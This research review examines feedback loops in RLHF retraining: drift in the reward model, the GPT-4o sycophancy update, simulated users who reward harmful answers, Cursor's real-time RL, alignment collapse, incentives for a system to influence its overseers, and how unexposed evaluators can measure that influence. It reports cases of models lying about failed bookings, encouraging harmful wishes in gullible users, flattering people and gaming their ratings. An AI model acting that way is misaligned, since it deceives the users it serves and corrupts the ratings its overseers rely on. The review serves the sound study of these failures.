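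When GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar answers, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 percent of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, so the reward model learned to favor both quality and the word "AI", which appeared more often in winning answers. One round of RLHF raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. Data from human raters was similarly lopsided. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 36 percent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 1.3 percent.

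Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds, restarting from the initial model each time and pooling the comparisons. The word "AI" took over in each of the first three rounds, spread more slowly in the fourth, and was largely suppressed in the fifth. By then almost every new answer contained it, so both answers in a new pair usually did, and comparing them no longer reinforced the word. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

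Five rounds are too few to tell whether this loop had settled. Once the word became rare, good answers containing it could again beat poor answers without it, and the word might return. The researchers also deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and whether such links arise in ordinary training is an open question. The next section covers alignment collapse, a related failure that Gauthier and colleagues studied.

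### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

A retraining loop can also settle on harmful behavior because the feedback rewards it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on these ratings and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used four settings:

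| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error, which they couldn't see | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk them out of it |
| Advice on a risky act | The conversation after they had gone ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
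| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model showed almost none of it except in the advice setting and in some agreement with users' politics. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of them exploitable, giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent were exploitable, the system learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while treating the rest normally. Average ratings would hardly reveal this, because even if every exploitable user switched from thumbs down to thumbs up, overall approval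 would rise by only 2 percentage points.

The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the system's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Those tests often failed to detect the harmful behavior, and when 2 percent of users were exploitable, they showed no difference from the original model. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the system stopped lying and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

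The loop settled in that satisfaction leveled off. The simulated users rated the same way in every round, so the harm came from a flaw in that fixed way of rating. The advice setting is closer to outcome performativity, because the system's first message changed what users did and therefore how they rated its later messages. Because the researchers chose how the simulated users would rate, the experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback, not how common such feedback is among real people.

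### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

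The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not give the signal's weight, but believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. The candid answer has the higher total as long as user ratings carry less than 40 percent of the weight. Several small changes could together push the weight past 40 percent, even if none would alone, and the preferred answer would then switch abruptly.

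OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on users' reactions. A loop that automatically kept whichever version users preferred would have kept this one. Staff withdrew it within days, so the episode doesn't show where further retraining would have led.

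OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might penalize flattery that users later regret. But collecting ratings later also gives the system more time to influence the people who give them.

User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares open models at successive stages of training and reports that training on example answers usually added the most sycophancy, while later preference training added little or none. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because an extra reward for pleasing users may have a different effect from ordinary preference training.

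### Loops in later products

Feedback loops can also run through a company's own training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that grew over several model generations. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often. The company later found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favored metaphors with goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other responses.

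The habit spread to answers without the personality, and some of the answers containing it became training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and even without the personality it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI designed the reward itself rather than basing it on user ratings, so this isn't a case of influenced overseers. But it shows that removing a faulty reward may not end a loop if answers the reward encouraged remain in the training data.

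Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the existing version, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

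The model also learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool requests, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell, and staff changed the reward to stop the decline. Without that change, the loop might have settled on a model that rarely edited anything, and users' reactions to the few remaining edits would have given little sign that it was avoiding others.

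*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the longest published record of a retraining loop with real users. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. Meta found users' own signals, such as thumbs up, too noisy to serve as the main reward and used them mostly to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long tests. Engagement doesn't measure overall quality, however. By the seventh version, the model scored 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68 percent for the model Meta had started from.

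The twelfth version was the exception. Depth of engagement, which measures how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9 percent. A reward model trained on user conversations had preferred the twelfth version's answers to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations had preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. The new version was giving kinds of answers that the reward model judged unreliably, and it was also using far more emojis. Staff changed the annotation guidelines and the data, and tried to keep the reward model's preference for each later version below 65 percent. This limits how much the system changes in each round, and the next three versions again increased engagement.

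Nie and colleagues call the process "fundamentally stable and convergent", because problems such as needless refusals rose in some versions and fell again within a few more. Staff brought about much of that recovery by changing the training, so it isn't evidence that the loop would settle by itself. Their figures also suggest that the reward model hadn't reached a performatively stable point. A stable reward model would predict the comparisons collected after its own deployment about as well as those it was trained on. This table gives the share of comparisons that successive reward models predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent:

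| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model's accuracy fell by between 11 and 16 points on the next batch, and retraining restored it each time. The last drop was the smallest, but one smaller drop is weak evidence that the loop was close to settling. The September model did no better than chance on the later batches of comparisons from live conversations with the characters.

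The table can't show why the data kept changing. Meta released new versions and features during this period, and annotators judged different conversations. The December model predicted the September comparisons as well as the September model had, so the annotators' standards probably hadn't reversed. But answers from different versions may differ in style, and a reward model could use those differences to learn a separate standard for each batch. Meta could have tested this by having annotators rejudge some September answers in December.

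## Should a system be trained to anticipate its effect on feedback?

Ordinary RLHF trains the system as if the reward model will never change, although developers will refit it to the system's later answers. Gauthier and colleagues show that accounting for this refitting during training can stop a system from exploiting the reward model's errors, as long as overseers' standards stay fixed. If the system can change those standards, the same training rewards it for doing so. The evidence consists of mathematics, toy simulations and a few experiments with language models, none of which used feedback from real people.

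### The missing half of the gradient

Let θ be the system's parameters and φ the reward model's. The system's objective $J(\theta,\phi)$ is its average score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each time the system changes, developers refit the reward model, which gives $\phi^*(\theta)$. A small change in θ therefore affects the objective in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta},\qquad F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$$

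The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which RLHF follows. The second, which standard training leaves out, is called parameter steering. It is the effect of the system's answers on the next reward model, and therefore on the system's own future scores.

A small example shows why that matters. Suppose a number $a$ describes how detailed an answer is, and the answer's true quality is $2a-a^2$, which peaks at 1 when $a=1$. The reward model cannot represent a peak because it can only learn a rate $w$ and score every answer $wa$. The penalty for drifting is $a^2/8$.

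If the reward model starts at $w=0.2$, the system's best choice is $a=0.8$. Overseers rate these answers 0.96, but the reward model scores them only 0.16. Refitting raises $w$, so the system adds detail, and this continues well past the best answer. If developers update the reward model a little at a time, the loop settles at $a=1.6$ and $w=0.4$, where true quality is 0.64. The score is also 0.64, so the reward model is accurate for the answers the system gives. But it predicts that quality rises by 0.4 per unit of detail, when quality there falls by 1.2 per unit.

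Parameter steering accounts for the difference. A reward model refitted to answers with detail $a$ learns $w=2-a$, so each extra unit of detail lowers $w$ by 1 and, at $a=1.6$, lowers the score by 1.6. Adding this −1.6 to 0.4 gives −1.2, the true slope. A system trained on both terms would settle at about $a=0.89$, with a quality of 0.99.

Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. The system moves to answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and refitting the reward model on those answers reinforces its errors. They prove that an idealized loop with a linear reward model overshoots the best attainable answer in the same way.

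### A correction with and without the truth

The steering term can be rewritten as an adjustment to the reward for each answer. The exact adjustment requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is impractical for a large model. The practical version of the correction for a prompt and answer $x$ is

$$-\big(r_\phi(x)-q(x)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x)\|^2$$

where $r_\phi(x)$ is the score and $q(x)$ is true quality. The last factor measures how strongly a training step on $x$ would change that answer's own score. Answers that the reward model overrates lose reward, and answers that it underrates gain some.

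Developers don't know $q$, so this version needs an "oracle" that supplies it. The oracle-free version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If refitting lowered the score, the earlier model had probably overrated the answer, so the correction is a penalty. For comparisons, the method uses the change in one answer's lead over another.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the oracle version in a simulation where an "answer" is a point in ten-dimensional space and true quality peaks at one spot. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. On average over five random seeds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away during the 4,000 rounds, while corrected training converged close to it.

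Ordinary training also did much better in this simulation with a better reward model. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past sample did too. But enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help.

The second test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the system wrote eight short answers to a prompt. Ordinary training chose the answer with the highest score, while corrected training added a correction to each score before choosing. The system then trained on the chosen answer, and the reward model trained on a simulated preference between that answer and a reference answer. Afterward, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the resulting systems on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

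| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle correction vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Oracle-free correction vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle correction vs oracle-free correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-free result is weak. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be 0.057 in a two-sided test. All training used a single random seed, so neither p-value accounts for how much the outcome would vary between training runs. The oracle-free estimate did have the same sign as the oracle's in 93 percent of cases, though. General knowledge scores were about 49 percent for all three systems, so the corrections didn't noticeably reduce ability.

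A bigger problem is that the oracle was a frozen copy of the starting model and rated each answer by how probable it was under that model. The oracle correction therefore favors answers the starting model was likely to give. Some of its advantage may come from keeping the system closer to the starting model, which none of the reported comparisons includes. The corrected system also declined some questions that the ordinary one got right, such as which vaccines permanently change a person's DNA (none do).

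Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural reward models don't have. They also acknowledge that their language-model test is a small proof of concept. In their ten-dimensional simulation, the loss curved downward in some direction at all 81 points they checked, but the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the full matrix.

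### If the system can change the ratings

All of this assumes that the system can't change its overseers' standards. The derivation extends to the case where it can, which Gauthier and colleagues don't cover.

Let $y_\theta(x)$ be the average rating that $x$ receives while the system with parameters θ is in use. With half the squared error as the loss, and leaving out any penalty, the refitted reward model satisfies

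$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r_\phi(x)-y_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x)\big]=0$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of the system's answers. A small change in θ disturbs this balance in two places. It changes which answers appear, which produces the steering term already described. It also changes $y_\theta$, the rating of any given answer. Differentiating the condition and solving for the movement in φ adds a third term to the system's gradient:

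$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,y_\theta(x)\big],\qquad v(x)=\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, and $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the system's answers. The weight $v(x)$ measures how much a higher rating for $x$ changes the system's average score. If the reward model can match the average rating of every kind of answer, $v$ is 1 for all of them. The extra term is then the rate at which the system can raise the ratings of the answers it already gives.

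Suppose an assistant can either answer plainly or add praise for the overseer's judgment. The plain answer has a true quality of 0.6 and the praising one 0.5, and overseers who have not been influenced rate both correctly. But praise makes overseers more lenient, so if a share $m$ of answers contains praise, every rating rises by $0.3m$. The example ignores the penalty for drifting and assumes that the reward model learns both average ratings exactly.

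| Part of the gradient | Effect of more praise on the objective, per unit of $m$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −0.1 |
| Steering through the reward model's errors | 0 |
| Influence on overseers | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.2 |

Ordinary training removes the praise because an answer without it always scores 0.1 higher. Training that fully anticipates its effect on feedback puts praise in every answer, which raises average ratings from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers true quality from 0.6 to 0.5.

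The useful part of the correction exists only because the reward model makes errors, so it is zero when the model fits the ratings perfectly (second row), while the influence term remains. Better reward models therefore reduce the benefit of foresight without reducing the incentive to influence people.

Asking overseers only which of two answers is better provides some protection, because leniency toward all answers cancels out. In Gauthier and colleagues' version for comparisons, however, the system's answer competes with one from a fixed reference model, so if exposure gives overseers a taste for the system's style, that preference doesn't cancel out. The extra term then has the same form as it does for ratings, with the probability of winning in place of the rating.

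The practical corrections don't compute this extra term, but influenced ratings can still distort them. In the earlier example, with $q=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, the score of an unchanged answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after one retraining. With true quality as the oracle, the correction would penalize the answer for being overrated by 0.2. The oracle-free version would give it a bonus because its score has risen. Using overseers' current ratings as the oracle would also give it a bonus, because its rating is by then 0.7.

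Methods that find the best policy by trial, such as Chen and Huang's algorithm, include the influence term because they measure each policy's return after the rewards have changed in response to it. If the reward is a person's approval, such a method would count approval that the system induced as a genuine gain.

### The case against optimizing through people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that developers should control how a system improves its results, as well as measure the results. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Both raise accuracy, but only the first is intended. The paper calls an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed if training would also lead the system to act on it. In the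 example above, the incentive to praise is present under both kinds of training, but ordinary training does not reveal it.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" shows how easily a hidden incentive can be revealed. In one of its tests, a program plays against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting in each round. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a program trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and simple learning algorithms did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The copied learners tended to be ones whose past choices had set up good rewards, and large populations often learned to cooperate even though the reward was unchanged.

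Without any such selection, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation coincided with good rewards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a more general reason for caution. In its example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system loses 100 points for the first recommendation because Bob dislikes it, then gains 100 for each later one because he has changed. Influencing him therefore produces a net gain from the third step onward. The paper proves a general result for a simple class of problems with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person can be satisfied better in the long run than the unchanged one, a system that maximizes satisfaction as people report it at the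 time will have an incentive to change them once it plans far enough ahead.

### Short-sighted training also drifts

The strongest reply is that short-sighted training also encourages systems to influence people, because some influence is rewarded immediately. The same paper describes a recommender that offers clickbait because it wins the next click, although users later lose trust in the recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

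A system can also influence its feedback as a side effect, even without an incentive to do so. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, so users' interests drifted under ordinary training too. Population-based training made the drift faster and, for interests, larger. Hardt's retraining loop also inflates scores without any planning.

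Varying the praise example shows both sides. The table assumes the same true qualities and ignores the penalty for drifting.

| How praise affects overseers | Ordinary training | Foresighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Their standards don't change | No praise | No praise |
| They become more lenient about every answer, by $0.3m$ | No praise | Praise in every answer |
| They come to like praising answers more, by $0.3m$ | Praise takes over if it starts above 33% | Praise takes over if it starts above 17% |
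| They like praise at first (0.7 against 0.6) but then rate everything lower, by $0.3m$ | Praise in every answer | No praise |

In the third row, both short-sighted and foresighted training can lock in the worse answer, but foresighted training does so from a wider range of starting points. In the last row, foresight helps because the negative influence term accounts for the loss of trust that short-sighted training ignores.

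The term depends only on whether ratings go up or down. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate algorithm made people's own judgments more accurate. If a chatbot taught overseers to notice its mistakes, they would rate its faulty answers lower, and foresighted training would penalize the chatbot for teaching them.

### Keeping the useful foresight

Foresight is best justified when overseers apply a standard that the system can't change, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests, and the reward model is too simple to learn that standard. The influence term is then zero, and the correction does what Gauthier and colleagues intend. Even then, their simulation suggests first trying a larger reward model and keeping the old data, since neither creates an incentive to influence anyone.

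Short-sighted training is the safer choice when overseers' standards can move and the gains from moving them come later. The company's A/B tests have to be short-sighted too, because they can favor influence even if no single training run does. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's influence went to the next. Rotation brought cooperation close to the level of simple learners in most settings, but it didn't work in the simulated news service.

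A middle option is to have a person supply the foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that almost any code would pass. Training with the overseer's forecasts produced lower measured reward but better code. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to set up high rewards or approvals at later steps, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive. The method therefore can't prevent flattery within a single answer. It also fails if the approval depends on how things turned out, and it may make systems less capable, so Farquhar and colleagues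 don't recommend it for current systems.

It may also be possible to keep the steering term and remove the influence term. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that can take a short path only by pushing a person into a river. An ordinary optimizer would push the person. The alternative objective evaluates each plan as if the agent did not affect the person's position, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round, while still responding to where the person really is.

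For retraining, this would mean letting the system's objective reflect how its answers change the reward model's errors, while calculating those errors as if overseers' standards had not changed. In the leniency example, only the −0.1 would remain, and the praise would disappear. Overseers might still change for other reasons, and Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. The calculation also needs an estimate of how people would have rated the answers if the system had never influenced them. Ratings from its regular overseers can't provide that estimate.

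## Can evaluators who have not seen the system reveal the drift?

Developers can estimate how far a system has moved its overseers by having two groups of people rate the same answers. One group has used or judged the system before, and the other consists of *unexposed evaluators*, who have never used or judged it or any earlier version. Any gap between the average ratings comes from differences between the groups. If exposure to the system was random, the gap estimates the system's influence. Google and Twitter have run comparisons of this kind on very large numbers of users. For overseers in a retraining loop, the evidence consists of worked examples and studies of related questions.

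### The comparison

In the running example, an answer of true quality 0.4 ended up with a score of 0.8, and exposed overseers also rated it 0.8. Unexposed evaluators would rate it 0.4. Since the exposed overseers' rating is $q+b\times s$, the gap between the two ratings is $b\times s$, and $b=(0.8-0.4)/0.8=0.5$.

Dividing by the score works only if a score of zero means no influence, and a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. A safer method is to use several answers and measure how the gap between exposed and unexposed overseers' ratings grows with the score. Suppose two answers score 0.8 and 0.2, and exposed overseers rate them 0.5 and 0.2 higher than unexposed ones do. Dividing each gap by its score gives 0.63 and 1.0, which can't both be right. The slope between the two answers is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is leniency that exposure has added to every rating.

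The comparison also distinguishes habit from effort-saving, which looked the same in the earlier example of two overseers. The habitual overseer's ratings end at 0.8, while an unexposed person gives 0.4. The effort-saving overseer's ratings also end at 0.4, so there is no gap to correct.

Random assignment is important because newcomers may differ from regular users for reasons unrelated to the system. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena, for instance, were already harsher than earlier users. A cleaner design is to recruit one pool of people, have a random half use the system for a month, and then have everyone judge the same answers without being told their source.

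### Estimating influence without a second group

Hardt's two-step method needs only the usual overseers. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in three successive rounds give $b=0.1/0.2=0.5$, as an earlier section explained. The stable signal is then $0.6-0.5\times0.4=0.4$, and retraining will settle at a score of $0.4/(1-0.5)=0.8$. Developers could stop after two retrainings and go straight to that end point. If they use a penalty of strength δ, they multiply both the ratio $b$ and the signal by $1+\delta$. They can also apply the method to each answer separately, so it can handle answers that differ in how persuasive they are.

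However, this method works only while the scores are still changing. Once the loop has settled, every round returns 0.8 and the ratio is zero divided by zero. A team that starts to worry about influence after its reward model has stopped changing cannot use it.

The method also fails if standards drift for some other reason. If overseers become 0.05 more generous after the second model is in use, the third score is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 instead of 0.7. The ratio becomes 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, which implies a signal of 0.3 and an end point of 1.2, when the real end point is 0.9. If a rival's better chatbot makes overseers 0.1 stricter, the third score is 0.6, the same as the second, and the system seems to have no influence. Hardt shows that when the signal or $b$ varies, each change in the scores includes that variation as well as the response to the last model, so the scores alone aren't enough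 to separate the two.

Adding a second group of evaluators who have not seen the system solves this, provided the outside change affects both groups equally. In the rival chatbot example, unexposed evaluators would give 0.3 and exposed ones 0.6 to an answer with a deployed score of 0.6. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by the deployed score again gives 0.5.

### How many ratings it takes

The standard formula for the number of ratings per group is

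$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. With yes-or-no approvals near 50 percent, σ is 0.5.

| Gap to detect | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 390 |
| 0.05 | about 1,570 |
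| 0.02 | about 9,800 |

The number of ratings needed depends on $b$, which is unknown. At a score of 0.8, the rough estimate of $b$ from the faces experiment (0.42) implies a gap of 0.34, which 35 ratings per group would be enough to detect. The estimate from the dots experiment (0.08) implies a gap of 0.064, which would take about 960 ratings per group.

These figures assume that every rating is independent, but ratings by the same person tend to be similar. If each person rates 20 answers and a tenth of the variance comes from differences between people, 2.9 times as many ratings are needed. Detecting a gap of 0.1 then takes about 1,140 ratings in each group, from 57 people.

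Following individual overseers over time is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a single researcher's rating of the same idea had to move by about 4.4 points on their 10-point scale before anyone could confidently call it a real change. Averages over many people can reveal much smaller shifts.

Testing whether influence raises one answer's ratings more than another's takes more data, because it compares two gaps. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the gaps takes about 785 ratings of each answer from each group, or 3,140 in total. This is the comparison that matters for ranking, since uneven influence is what puts a worse answer first.

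### How online platforms do it

Google's advertising researchers faced a similar problem with users who learn to ignore ads. Showing more ads brings more clicks at first, but over months people may become less willing to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they couldn't isolate this slow change by modeling because seasonal changes and other updates to the system could easily hide it.

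The researchers show one group of browsers the new ads for the whole study. Each day, they also draw a new group at random from a large pool that almost always gets the old ads, and show it the new ads for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of ads on the same day, so a difference in their clicks comes from what they saw before. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

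Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen drove the change. Because of these results, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

For chatbots, the daily draw would mean rotating annotators. People who normally rate human-written text, or answers from an old model, would spend one day rating the new system's answers alongside its regular overseers. Google's design is simpler and takes even less work. After an A/B test ends, both groups get the same version, and any remaining difference in their behavior is due to the test. Companies that already run A/B tests on chatbots could ask both groups to rate the same set of answers afterward. This would measure how much more one version influences people than the other, but not the influence the two versions have in common.

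*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon et al., 2026) gets more precise estimates from the same data by pooling people who joined at different times. People who joined in week 2 have six weeks' more experience than people who joined in week 8, and the same is true of weeks 3 and 9, so each pair of groups gives its own estimate of the effect of six weeks of exposure. In simulations that added artificial effects to real click data from 41,768 users, pooling halved the width of the confidence interval compared with Google's design.

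Some platforms keep a permanent holdout group. When Twitter introduced its personalized feed in 2016, it excluded a random 1 percent of users, who continued to see posts in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group of nearly two million daily active accounts to measure the effect of personalization. In Canada, personalization raised the reach of Liberal legislators' posts by 43 percent and that of Conservatives' by 167 percent.

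The Twitter study measured what the system showed people, not how they judged it. It also illustrates how a system can influence a holdout group. People in the control group still saw posts that users with personalized feeds had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the feed, so the system changed during the test, partly in response to it.

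Outsiders can measure a platform's influence too. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of search engines over what people click. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their ordinary search results. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Performative power is the effect of the most influential change a platform could make, so the effect of any change researchers test is a lower bound. *Performative Power* (2022) had already derived such a bound from advertising data, where the top slot drew 21 percent more clicks than the second.

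An extension like this could randomly alter a chatbot's answers, for example by removing their formatting, and record how users react. But the experiment varied the arrangement between searches, so it measured only immediate responses. Detecting a lasting change in people's standards requires comparing groups with different histories of exposure.

### Who counts as unexposed

Most people who are willing to rate chatbot answers have already used some chatbot. If they have picked up part of the same influence, the comparison understates that influence, as it did at Twitter. In the running example, evaluators with half of the regular overseers' exposure effect would rate the answer 0.6 instead of 0.4. The gap would be 0.2, the estimate of $b$ would be 0.25, and developers who subtracted the apparent influence would put the answer's quality at 0.6. A comparison with people new to one company's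 system therefore measures only that system's extra influence, beyond the effect chatbots in general have already had on people's expectations.

Long-running groups also change in composition. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses survivorship bias, selection bias and the instability of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser. All three have counterparts in oversight. Overseers who dislike a system may quit, leaving a larger share of people who like it in the experienced group, even if nobody's taste has changed. An existing user who opens a new account looks like a newcomer.

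Unexposed evaluators also become exposed as they work. In the faces experiment, the classifier's influence was small over the first 50 trials but large by the 300th. If rating chatbot answers works similarly, a few dozen ratings per person might be safe, but a few hundred would not be. Rotating evaluators solves this only if the pool is large and the effects wear off between turns. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last. Even practice with the form can affect ratings, and Zhang and colleagues say it may have done so in their second wave.

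### When the newcomers are wrong

A gap between the ratings of experienced users and those of evaluators new to the system shows that exposure changed the ratings, but not which group is closer to true quality. Experienced users may have learned to notice when a system's outputs seem better than they are.

Research on recognizing AI-written text gives some evidence that evaluators unfamiliar with a system may miss its habits. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four annotators who didn't use language models for writing flagged 56.7 percent of AI-generated articles as AI-generated, but also 52.5 percent of human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used the models for writing flagged 92.7 percent of the AI-generated articles and 3.3 percent of the human-written ones. They knew which words the models overuse, while the others treated any fancy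 word as a sign of AI.

These groups are tiny, and other results disagree. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who used language models more often were no better at spotting AI text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research in which seeing more mixed human and AI content online didn't improve detection and may have made AI text seem more human. Training people to spot AI text raises their accuracy only to about 55 percent, according to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). One possible explanation is that people learn a model's habits by working closely with its text, not just by seeing it. All of these studies test whether people can tell who wrote a text, which is easier to score than whether they notice its mistakes.

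If experience with the system does help users judge its answers, comparing their ratings with newcomers' can mislead developers. Suppose a polished but wrong answer has a true quality of 0.4. Newcomers rate it 0.7, while regular users, who have learned to distrust the style, rate it 0.5. Developers could mistake the gap of −0.2 for unfair fatigue with the style and "correct" the score from 0.5 to 0.7, further from the truth. They also need ratings from experts who have enough time to check at least a sample of the answers.

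The ability to recognize AI writing also weakens blind rating. Hiding which system wrote an answer keeps raters from reacting to the system's name, but someone who can recognize AI-written articles nine times out of ten may well recognize a familiar chatbot's answers.

### Measuring the drift or training on the new labels

Developers can use unexposed evaluators only to measure influence, or they can also train the reward model on those evaluators' ratings. The earlier example of uneven influence shows the difference. Retraining had settled on scores of 0.667 for a plain correct answer and 1.0 for a persuasive wrong one, although uninfluenced people rated them 0.6 and 0.4. The average influence coefficient, weighted by the answers' scores, is 0.4, so a developer who knows only the average would multiply both scores by 0.6.

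| | Plain correct answer | Persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the loop settles | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Corrected for average influence | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Trained on unexposed ratings | 0.600 | 0.400 |

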